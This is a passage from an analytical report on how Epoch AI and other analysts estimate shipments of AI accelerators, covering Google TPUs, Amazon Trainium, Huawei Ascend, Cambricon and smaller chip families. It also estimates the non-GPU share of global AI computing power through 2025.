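- the logic die, from TSMC's wafer prices, the size of the die and the proportion of dies that work
- the high-bandwidth memory, from its capacity and reported memory prices
- advanced packaging, which joins the die and the memory in one module
- power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

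A TPU v7 (Ironwood) costs a total of $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom sells it at a gross margin of about 60%. Production costs are then about 40% of the price, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500. The median price in Epoch AI's full simulation is slightly lower.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
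| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 |
| v6e (Trillium) | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 2.3 |

These prices cover the module but not networking. The revenue figure also excludes networking, which Broadcom counts separately.

The evidence for the 60% margin is mostly hints. In early 2024, Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75%. During 2025, Broadcom repeatedly indicated that margins on custom chips were lower than its overall margin, and the bank UBS estimated them at 55%. In early 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said that margins on AI chips would be fairly consistent with those in the rest of the semiconductor business, which were 68%. Epoch AI uses a range of 50% to 65%.

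A TPU v7 that costs $5,050 to make would sell for $10,100 at a 50% margin and $14,400 at 65%, so the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower margin. The full range of production costs changes the estimated number of chips by only about 20%.

Outside price estimates mostly support the model. One research firm's figures for the v5e, v5p and v6e are very close to Epoch AI's medians. For the v7, the same firm gave $8,000, while an analyst gave $13,000 and The Information, a technology news site, reported $12,000. If the v7 cost $8,000, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips than at $12,000.

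Nvidia's B200 gives a rough test of estimating a chip's price from its production cost and the seller's margin. Epoch AI put the B200's production cost at about $6,400, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a margin of 75–80%. That is reasonably close to the average price of about $33,000 implied by Huang's figure of three million Blackwells, which included the more expensive GB300. The method is harder to apply to TPUs because Broadcom has never published its margin on them, whereas Nvidia publishes its company-wide margin.

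### From spending to chips

The last input is the production mix. For TPUs, Epoch AI estimates each version's share of the chips rather than its share of the revenue, so the formula changes a little:

TPUs shipped = Google's spending ÷ average price, with each version's price weighted by its share of the chips

Google doesn't publish its mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI infers it from announcement dates, press reports and conversations with people who know the business. Epoch understands that a TPU production line switches quickly from one version to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Two TPU lines run in parallel, one for cheaper inference chips (v5e, then v6e) and one for larger training chips (v5p, then v7). Production can start before a chip is announced. Google announced the v5e in August 2023, several months after substantial production had begun.

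As an example for 2025, suppose that 65% of the TPUs were v6e, 25% were v5p and 10% were v7. This roughly fits Epoch AI's assumptions that v5p production stayed level during the year and that the v7 arrived only in the second half. The average price is then about $5,400, and $12 billion buys 2.2 million TPUs, worth 2.1 million H100e. Other mixes give different results for the same money:

| v6e | v5p | v7 | Average price | TPUs | H100e |
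|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | $5,080 | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 65% | 25% | 10% | $5,365 | 2.2 million | 2.1 million |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | $5,650 | 2.1 million | 1.9 million |
| 55% | 25% | 20% | $6,155 | 1.9 million | 2.1 million |

From the first row to the third, the number of TPUs falls by a tenth and the computing power by more than a fifth. A v6e provides nearly three times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as a v5p, so the total in H100e depends heavily on the split between those two. The split between v6e and v7 hardly affects the total because their prices are roughly proportional to their speeds.

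In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its model to assume that Google switched to new TPU generations faster. In the revised model, v5e shipments end in 2024, the v6e becomes dominant by the first quarter of 2025, and the v7 begins to replace it in the third quarter. Epoch AI also slightly lowered the margins it assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5% and their total cost by 3%, but raised their total computing power by 36%.

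Estimates of total computing power can depend heavily on one TPU version. In that revision, Epoch AI estimates 301,000 v5e, 134,000 v5p and 173,000 v6e chips for the last quarter of 2024. The v6e was 28% of the chips but 57% of the computing power. The quarterly figures for 2024 add up to 2.2 million TPUs but only 0.73 million H100 equivalents.

### How wide the ranges are

Epoch AI expresses its uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a value for each input from its assumed range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the estimate, and the middle 90% is the confidence interval. This interval is narrower than one that combines the extremes, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their limits at once. The lowest production cost and margin would give a TPU v7 a price of $9,200, and the highest would give $15,700,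 but the simulated range is $9,800 to $14,700.

The uncertainty intervals for TPUs are much wider than those for Nvidia's GPUs. For the last quarter of 2024, the 90% interval for the v6e runs from 118,000 to 242,000 chips, or from about 30% below the median to 40% above it. The interval for the H100 and H200 together runs from 580,000 to 797,000, or about 15–17% either side of the median.

Broadcom's margin is probably the most important single input to the estimated number of TPUs, since its range alone changes the result by a factor of 1.4. The range in Google's spending, $11–13 billion, changes it by a factor of 1.2. For computing power, the mix matters at least as much as the margin, and it has the least public evidence of any input.

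The simulation accounts only for the uncertainties its designers included. The 36% revision came from a better estimate of when production lines switched, which more sampling from the old ranges could not have provided. Google has also made no disclosure like Huang's that could be used to check the total. The TPU estimates are precise enough to show that Google bought about two million chips in 2025, but not whether its computing power grew by a third more or less than expected.

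### Sales to buyers other than Google

Through 2025, Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, so one price applied to all of them. On Broadcom's December 2025 earnings call, CEO Hock Tan named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion TPU order (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, Broadcom was to sell Anthropic about 400,000 v7 chips directly for that amount. That is $25,000 per chip, twice the estimated price of the module.

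The extra $13,000 presumably pays for the rest of the machine, though some of it may reflect a different profit margin. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* (2025) describes the outside sales as systems, which would include boards, racks and cabling as well as chips. Dividing the $10 billion by $12,000 would give about 830,000 chips, more than double the real number.

Rented TPUs don't cause this problem, because Google still buys them from Broadcom. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's commitment at over 400,000 TPUs bought directly and over 600,000 rented through Google's cloud.

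Because of direct sales, Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue is also no longer nearly the same as the TPU's share. The bank HSBC expected Google's share to drop to 78% in 2026, from about 90% the year before. Anthropic's TPU purchases lower only Google's share, while other customers' own chips lower both. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan said in June that OpenAI's own chip would enter production in late 2026 and that shipments to two unnamed customers would begin around the same time.

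The list of TPU buyers is also growing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites October reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will rent them out. New contracts may differ in price and in whether they include the rest of the rack. Epoch AI's documentation says that once outside sales begin, its TPU prices will reflect the average that all customers pay. This correction is right in principle, but it requires knowing how many chips each customer bought and on what terms.

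TPUs that Google makes with MediaTek create the opposite problem, because they add nothing to Broadcom's revenue. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* attributes the TPU 8i and two cheaper versions, the v7e and v8e, to MediaTek. But *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom said on its September 2026 call that it had begun shipping the 8i itself. Both companies may supply it, or the division of work may have changed after the spring.

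According to Tom's Hardware, MediaTek first booked 20,000 wafers of TSMC's advanced packaging for its TPU work, and the allocation could reach 150,000 by 2027. If each wafer held 20 chips, the first booking would be enough for 400,000 TPUs. FundaAI, an investment newsletter, independently projects 400,000 units in 2026 of an eighth-generation TPU code-named Zebrafish, which is apparently the MediaTek chip. It expects production to rise only in the fourth quarter. If that timing is right, MediaTek's chips made little difference to the total before October.

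### The third quarter of 2026

Epoch AI's latest TPU estimate, from 4 November 2026, covers only Broadcom's shipments, so the MediaTek problem doesn't affect it. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the quarter before, and that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e.

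Broadcom's own results give the revenue behind this. Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026) reports $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter that ended on 2 August, up 54% on the previous one. A rough reconstruction can start from the 2025 assumptions, with 65% of the revenue from custom accelerators and 90% of that from TPUs, and then change one assumption at a time:

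| Assumption | TPU revenue | Average price | TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2025, every TPU a v7 at $12,000 | $9.8 billion | $12,000 | 810,000 |
| TPUs only 78% of custom revenue | $8.5 billion | $12,000 | 710,000 |
| A quarter of the TPUs sold in systems at $25,000 per chip | $9.8 billion | $15,250 | 640,000 |

The 2025 assumptions give almost exactly 800,000 chips, which leaves little room for system sales. Even if all custom revenue came from TPUs, Broadcom could have sold no more than about 100,000 of those chips at $25,000 and the rest at $12,000. This is possible, since most of Anthropic's order may have shipped later. Insider Monkey's *Broadcom’s Anthropic Ramp Puts Google’s TPU Business in a Different Light* reports that Broadcom expected to accelerate Ironwood deliveries to Anthropic in its fourth quarter. If a large part of the order had already shipped, 800,000 would be too high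 unless custom chips had grown to more than 65% of AI revenue.

The growth rates are also hard to reconcile, because the number of TPUs grew by 65% and Broadcom's AI revenue by only 54%, even though the average TPU became more powerful and so probably more expensive. Either TPUs made up a larger share of the revenue than in the previous quarter, or their average price fell. A larger share is plausible, but Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* notes that Broadcom's chips for OpenAI and Meta were also ramping up, which would reduce the TPU share.

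In the second quarter, shipments came to about 485,000 chips and 1 million H100e, or 2.1 H100e per chip, which is what a mix of 80% v7 and 20% v6e would give. In the third quarter, the average rose to 2.5, slightly above the 2.3 of a v7. Rounding or some faster eighth-generation chips could explain most of the excess. Either way, shipments included very few of the older v6e chips, so the mix, which was a major difficulty in the 2025 estimates, matters much less here than the price.

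Shipped chips are not necessarily running. According to Millward, Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips but wondered whether customers would deploy them on time. Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered, so a delay at the data centre wouldn't lower its figure.

For its fourth quarter, Broadcom forecast AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion, 30% more than in the third. If the average price and TPU share stayed the same, that would mean about 1.04 million TPUs. The real number would be lower if Broadcom sold more systems to Anthropic. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the 4.3 million TPUs that, according to The Next Web, Google projects for 2026. Even if first-quarter shipments matched those of the second quarter, Broadcom would ship only about 2.8 million TPUs for the year. MediaTek would have to supply the other 1.5 million, almost four times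 FundaAI's forecast for Zebrafish. More likely, Google's projection was too high or counts chips at an earlier stage of production.

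## How shipments of Trainium and the smaller chip families are inferred

Amazon keeps its Trainium chips in its own data centres and rents them out, so shipments can't be estimated by dividing revenue by a sale price. In July, Amazon (2026) put the size of its "chips business" at more than $25 billion a year. But that figure combines Trainium with Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and a rented chip earns revenue every year it is in use.

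Analysts estimate chip shipments from the data centres that hold the chips or from the scarce factory inputs used to make them. Trainium2 is the best test of both methods because Amazon disclosed a total after the estimates had come out.

### The Trainium2 estimate

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2–3 million. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. It uses satellite images and Amazon's statements to count about 1.3 million chips at two sites, one million in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the rest near Canton, Mississippi. It then roughly doubles that count, on the judgement that the two sites held about half of all Trainium2 chips.

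Epoch AI later replaced the single guess of one half with two separate shares:

total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

Epoch AI set the first share, Rainier's portion of Anthropic's Trainium capacity, at 70–85%. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before the two sites opened, was about 15% of its year-end capacity, so Rainier was unlikely to hold more than 85%. The second share, 60–90%, was a rough guess. Epoch AI also cut its count for the two sites to 1.03 million. The simulation gave 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million.

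On 5 February, Amazon (2026) announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI adopted that figure in March, cutting its total by about 1.1 million chips, or 0.7 million H100e. The table shows the premises the method would need to give the right answer.

| | Chips at the two sites | Their share of all Trainium2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January estimate | 1.3 million | 52% | 2.5 million |
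| Later model, using the middle of each range | 1.03 million | 58% | 1.8 million |
| Disclosed total, if the later site count is right | 1.03 million | 74% | 1.4 million |
| Disclosed total, if the later shares are right | 0.81 million | 58% | 1.4 million |

At least part of the error was in the site count. If the two sites had held 1.3 million chips, they would have held 93% of the disclosed total, which SemiAnalysis' 15% figure rules out. The January count included the one million chips that Amazon planned to have running in New Carlisle by the end of the year. You et al. acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this, but thought Amazon had very likely bought the chips.

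Amazon's February announcement still described Rainier as having "500,000+" chips. Epoch AI notes that Amazon often uses the name for New Carlisle alone. If New Carlisle has 500,000 chips and Mississippi has 320,000, the middle values of the two shares give a total of 1.41 million, almost exactly the disclosed number. Most of the discrepancy would then come from the site count. But Amazon had already given nearly the same figure for Rainier in October, so the 500,000 figure may have been out of date by February.

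If Epoch AI's later count of 1.03 million is right, the shares were the larger source of error. There was some evidence for a higher share at the time. In October 2025, as Rainier was coming into use, Amazon reported that its Trainium2 business had grown 150% in a quarter, which means 60% of that quarter's revenue was new. If all the new revenue came from Rainier, its sites already made up at least 60% of the rented fleet, though their share of all chips would be lower because Amazon also uses some itself.

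Tom's Hardware reports that the head of Amazon's cloud division said in December 2025 that it had deployed "more than 1 million" Trainium processors. An executive promoting the chip would probably have given a higher number if the company had 2.5 million, which was another reason to doubt that figure.

### What "landed" may mean

Amazon said "over 1.4 million" on its earnings call, so the disclosed figure is a lower bound. It is probably close to the actual number, because Amazon would have said 1.5 million if it had reached that.

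By "landed", Amazon could have meant either delivered or running. Epoch AI counts delivered chips, but Amazon's remark that Trainium2 was fully subscribed suggests that it meant running ones. Andy Jassy said in July that Amazon typically buys servers a few months before it puts them into service, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In Epoch AI's revised timeline, about 650,000 Trainium2 chips arrived in the second half of 2025, or about 110,000 a month. If installation took two months, Amazon had received about 200,000 more chips than it was running.

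But the figure may be too high for the end of 2025, because it seems to describe 5 February rather than 31 December. At the same pace, about 125,000 chips would have arrived between those dates. Epoch AI kept 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025 and suggested an error of around 10%.

Shipments of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips are much less certain. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips of all types in 2024, which would leave about a million older chips after subtracting Trainium2. A SemiAnalysis chart implies only about 200,000. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expected Amazon's shipments to more than double in 2025, which fits the lower number much better, because if Amazon had shipped a million older chips in 2024, its shipments would have fallen in 2025. Even a million older chips would add only about a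 fifth to Amazon's total computing power, because each is around 30% as fast as a Trainium2.

### Trainium volumes since February 2026

Amazon has not disclosed a separate number for Trainium3. Jassy wrote in a letter published by Amazon that the chip had only started shipping at the beginning of 2026 and was nearly fully subscribed.

On 29 April, Amazon (2026) said it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the past 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. This provides a second, independent test of the January estimate. On the original timeline, about 1.6 million Trainium2 chips arrived between April and December 2025. Another quarter at the same pace would bring the total to almost 2.2 million, leaving no room for Nvidia GPUs. The corrected timeline gives about 1.2 million, or 58% of the 2.1 million.

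Adding at least 1.05 million chips to the roughly half a million that had arrived by March 2025 gives a minimum of about 1.6 million Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips by spring 2026. The actual number could easily be 1.8 million or more, since "more than half" is only a lower bound.

In October, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is roughly 570,000 chips a quarter, or 2.25 million a year, including Nvidia's GPUs. If Trainium's share were still 58%, Amazon would be installing about 330,000 Trainium chips a quarter.

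This is surprisingly close to the pace of the year before, but a switch to faster chips could hide a lot of growth in computing power. In 8-bit operations, 330,000 Trainium2 chips are worth about 220,000 H100e, and the same number of Trainium3 chips are worth 420,000. Until Amazon publishes the split between the two, its recent additions in H100e are uncertain by almost a factor of two.

### Packaging and memory as limits

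The other approach starts at the factory. Most large accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. TSMC does most of the packaging for chips designed outside China, using a process called CoWoS. If analysts know how much of the capacity each designer has booked, they can estimate its output:

chips = packaging wafers booked × packages per wafer × proportion that work

Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's allocation at about 595,000 wafers, or 60% of the total, Broadcom's at 150,000 and AMD's at 105,000. That implies a total of around a million wafers and leaves roughly 140,000 for everyone else, including Amazon. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which is 28 times the area of a 2,500-square-millimetre package, a size near the limit for conventional designs. The round edge wastes space, so 20 packages per wafer is a reasonable estimate.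 At that rate, 140,000 wafers would be enough for about 2.8 million chips.

This method did well on Trainium2. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024 and a two-year total of about 1.375 million. In January 2026, You et al. thought the forecast looked too low because their own count of the chips in Rainier was higher.

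One success doesn't prove that packaging forecasts are generally accurate. Morgan Stanley also expected 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025, and Jassy's letter suggests that few or none of those shipped before 2026. Timing could explain part of the gap, since chips are packaged before servers are assembled and delivered. The method also misses chips that don't use HBM, such as Groq's.

HBM limits Huawei's production more than packaging does, because Huawei can no longer freely buy memory abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei will produce about one two-hundredth as much computing power as Nvidia.

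That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's reported target of 600,000 Ascend 910C chips for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the designers it tracks sold over 10 million H100e in 2025. Even if Nvidia alone sold 25 million in 2026, a two-hundredth of that would be 125,000 H100e, or about 160,000 910C chips. Huawei could make more if it still has stockpiled imported memory, which this comparison leaves out. Otherwise, it will probably miss the target by a wide margin.

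### Huawei and Cambricon

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by a factor of four. The table converts them to H100e at about 0.34 per 910B and 0.79 per 910C.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 570,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 400,000 |
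| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given | at least 240,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000–160,000 |

Until the US tightened its export controls, Huawei got many of its processor dies from TSMC and its memory from abroad. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If it did, the low figure measures how many chips China can make by itself, while the higher ones measure how many Huawei had.

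The other estimates disagree mainly about the mix of chips. SemiAnalysis' total chip count is only 15% higher than that of Bernstein, an investment research firm, but its total in H100e is over 40% higher because it includes many more 910Cs. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, which is sensible because SemiAnalysis' work is more detailed and the other estimates appear only as numbers in news reports. However, this means Epoch AI's figure is far from an independent confirmation of SemiAnalysis' estimate.

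Factory yield is another source of disagreement. SemiAnalysis describes yields at SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, as poor, and Tom's Hardware gives about 20% for the 910C. At such a low yield, small errors in the figure greatly change the estimated number of chips. If the true yield were 30%, the same number of wafers would produce 50% more chips.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 is 450,000–620,000 H100e. Bernstein's and the Commerce Department's estimates both fall outside that interval, which seems too narrow for a number that rests largely on one firm's research.

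Data-centre evidence can't establish how many chips were shipped, as Huawei's Horinger site shows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100e in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment. Analysts estimated the power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They judged that a building was running when it looked complete and its cooling fans left coloured streaks in the image. The streaks appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the fan blades move in between.

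| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Late December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The conversion from power to computing depends heavily on the type of chip. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 0.7 for a rack of Nvidia GB200s. An analyst who assumed the site ran GB200s would have credited it with 250,000 H100e, three times the correct figure. The projections need further assumptions. For the fifth building, Epoch AI multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips by 76%, the reported rack occupancy in the area.

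If all of Horinger's chips were 910Cs, there would be about 100,000 of them. Epoch AI thinks the site has both 910Bs and 910Cs, so the number is probably higher. The count is only a lower bound on Huawei's production, because no one has good evidence of what share of all Ascends are at Horinger. The site's 81,000 H100e equal only about 11% of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

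Cambricon is much easier to count because it is a listed company that publishes unit sales. Its annual report gives 117,436 chips sold in 2025, but this includes small "edge" chips for use outside data centres. Epoch AI removed them in three steps:

1. The growth rates in the report imply that Cambricon sold 38,943 chips in 2024 and produced about 25,042 Siyuan 590s. The difference, 13,901, is the estimate for edge chips.
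2. Edge revenue that year was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip.
3. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is 7,204 chips, which leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

The first step is weak because it subtracts chips produced from chips sold, and Cambricon could have sold some from stock. But even if Cambricon had sold no edge chips in 2025, the estimated number of Siyuan 590s would rise by only 7%. The implied price of 58,760 yuan (about $8,500) is also just below the reported market range of 60,000–80,000 yuan, as expected if large buyers got discounts.

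The speed of Cambricon's chip is less certain than the number sold, but at 0.26 H100e each, the 2025 sales come to 29,000 H100e, about a twentieth of Huawei's. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes this as a tripling of output, but it would be more than four times the 2025 sales in the annual report.

### The families that Epoch AI leaves out

Epoch AI believes the chip families missing from its database together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into individual companies, supply-chain estimates, and the argument that people in the industry would be talking about any newcomer as large as AMD or Trainium.

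We can test the claim by using a generous estimate for each family. Epoch AI estimated the stock of the chips it tracks at about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the chips it doesn't track would need to add about 2.2 million to make up 10% of the combined stock.

- **MTIA:** Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands". Most were probably the first two generations, which have a small fraction of an H100's speed. If there were 900,000 at a fifth of an H100 each, they would come to 180,000 H100e.
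- **Gaudi:** Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 for about $3 billion, or $12,000 to $15,000 each. A Gaudi 3 roughly equals an H100 on paper. Intel had already missed a $500 million target in 2024, equivalent to about 40,000 chips at those prices. Counting both targets in full gives 290,000 H100e, but Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025, so actual sales were probably far lower.
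- **Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova:** Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025. At an assumed $10,000 per H100e, that would be 50,000 H100e. Allowing the same for each of the other two gives 150,000, although neither has published enough to check this.
- **Maia:** Microsoft has published no volumes. Since the Maia 100 never ran AI services at scale, 100,000 H100e is probably a high guess for 2025.

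The sum is about 720,000 H100e, or 3.5% of the total. It leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Baidu and Alibaba, but they would have needed to supply another 1.5 million H100e to push the share past the 10% limit. That is nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025, so the claim was almost certainly true at the end of that year.

The assumption that the smaller chip families add little to the total is harder to defend for late 2026, because the new chips are much faster. Based on the makers' specifications, a Maia 200 is worth about 2.5 H100 equivalents and an MTIA 400 about 3, so one MTIA 400 could add as much to the total as 15 of Meta's older chips. Cerebras has also signed a major deal with OpenAI, and Amazon plans to offer Cerebras hardware to its cloud customers.

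The rest of the market has grown too. If sales of computing power in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, in line with the recent trend, the tracked stock would reach about 45 million H100e by the end of the year. The missing families would then need 5 million H100e to make up 10% of the total, so they would have to add over 4 million that year, or about 1.6 million chips of the Maia 200 and MTIA 400 class.

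Packaging capacity makes that unlikely. The three largest customers left 140,000 wafers for everyone else. At 20 chips per wafer, Amazon would need about 60,000 of those, and MediaTek booked at least 20,000 for TPUs. That leaves at most about 60,000 wafers, enough for 1.2 million chips. Broadcom's allocation would cover about 3 million chips, of which roughly 2.8 million would be TPUs, leaving about 200,000 for Meta and Broadcom's other customers. The missing families could therefore have obtained at most about 1.4 million packages, and only if they received all the spare capacity.

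The 10% limit therefore probably still holds for the stock, though the missing families' share is now more likely to be 4–7% than the roughly 3% of a year earlier. The limit is less certain for new shipments. If Meta and Microsoft deploy their latest chips on a large scale while OpenAI's own chip enters production, the missing families could exceed 10% of a quarter's shipments in 2027, well before they reach 10% of the stock.

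## The non-GPU share of the world's AI chips

At the end of 2025, non-GPU accelerators made up about 27% of the world's AI computing power (plausible range 24–30%), up from about 20% a year earlier. Google's TPUs accounted for over two-thirds of that non-GPU computing power. The non-GPU share seems to have changed little in the first seven months of 2026, because the rest of the market grew about as fast as TPU shipments.

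### The stock at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It puts Google's TPUs at "almost 4 million" H100e, with an interval of 3.1–4.5 million. The TPU rows in the quarterly table of Epoch AI's sales data add up to 3.1 million H100e by 2 November 2025. Extending October's pace to the end of December gives a more exact figure of 3.7 million.

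Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips come to 0.94 million H100e, and the table's Ascend rows for 2024 and 2025 add up to 0.71 million. The share depends on how many of these families an analyst includes:

| Chips counted | H100e added | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| TPU | 3.7 million | 18% |
| and Trainium2 | 0.94 million | 23% |
| and Ascend | 0.71 million | 27% |
| and older Amazon chips, Cambricon | 0.1–0.2 million | 27–28% |
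| and a generous allowance for MTIA, Maia, Gaudi and others | 0.7 million | 30% |

The custom share is close to 23%, and the best single estimate of the non-GPU share is 27%. The non-Nvidia share was about 34%, which also includes around 1.2 million H100e of AMD's GPUs.

The TPU estimate is the largest source of uncertainty. The non-GPU share ranges from 24% at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for TPUs to 30% at the top. An error in the GPU count matters less. Nvidia's disclosed figure for the period up to October 2025 was 0.9 million H100e above Epoch AI's model, and adding that many GPUs lowers the share from 27% to 26%. Replacing Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output with Bernstein's lower one reduces the share by about half a percentage point. If these errors are independent, the combined range is about 24–30%.

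Past revisions suggest that this range is not too wide. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, or about 0.8 million H100e, and in March it cut its Trainium2 estimate by about 0.7 million. The two changes nearly cancelled out, but either one alone would have moved the non-GPU share by about three percentage points.

### How the share grew

Until 2026, the best-known public series on the stock of AI computing power, from Epoch AI, covered only Nvidia and so left out non-GPU chips. Using that series, Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. Google's TPUs were the obvious omission, and in 2024 Epoch AI estimated separately that Google had TPUs amounting to at least 600,000 H100 equivalents.

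That early estimate has held up well. In the current table, the stock of TPUs passes 0.6 million H100e in the third quarter of 2024 and reaches 0.9 million by the end of the year. The match is only approximate because the current series starts in late 2022 and leaves out older TPUs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first combined count in January 2026, putting the world total at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January. The count rose to 20 million by April, mostly because it now included the last months of 2025.

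Adding up the quarterly figures by year, with Trainium2 corrected to the disclosed total, gives this history:

| Year | Non-GPU shipments (H100e) | All shipments (H100e) | Non-GPU share of shipments | Non-GPU share of stock at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 million | 1.3 million | 15% | 13% |
| 2024 | 1.1 million | 5.0 million | 22% | 20% |
| 2025 | 4.0 million | 13.2 million | 30% | 27% |

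The table leaves out Amazon's older chips because estimates of their number differ by a factor of five. The table's 2025 total is well above the lower bound of "over 10 million" in Epoch AI's general description.

The increase in 2024 is partly an artefact of missing data. Epoch AI has figures for Amazon, Huawei and AMD only from 2024 onwards, so the 2023 row compares Google with Nvidia alone. TPUs made up about 15% of shipments in both years, and the increase comes from chip families that the 2023 figures don't cover. Some of those chips existed in 2023, so the true 2023 share was probably a little higher than 15%.

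The 2025 increase is much better supported. The TPU share of shipments rose from 15% to 21%, mainly because Google replaced slow chips with faster ones. The average TPU shipped was worth 0.33 H100e in 2024 and 0.95 in 2025. The number shipped rose by only about 30%, but their total computing power nearly quadrupled.

### How shipments change the stock

The share of shipments has been higher than the share of the stock in every year so far, and the gap between them shows where the stock is heading. The relation is a weighted average:

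new stock share = old stock share × (1 ÷ g) + shipment share × (1 − 1 ÷ g)

Here g is the factor by which the whole stock grows over the period. In 2025 the stock tripled, so a third of the chips at the end of the year were old and two-thirds were new. A third of 20% plus two-thirds of 30% is 27%, as in the table.

Shipments have recently been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued for long enough, the stock would grow at the same rate, and 60% of it would always be less than a year old. Suppose the non-GPU share had been steady at 25% in both shipments and stock, and the shipment share then jumped to 35%. After a year, the stock share would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 35%, or 31%. After two years it would be 33%.

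A single quarter at 35% instead of 25% would raise the non-GPU share of the stock by only two points. The share would also change more slowly if growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year. Only a third of the stock would then be new after a year, and a year at 35% would raise the non-GPU share to 28% instead of 31%.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. This hardly affects the result, because chips sold before 2024 were only about 8% of the stock at the end of 2025. Even if operators had scrapped all of them, the non-GPU share would have been 28% instead of 27%.

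### The share in 2026

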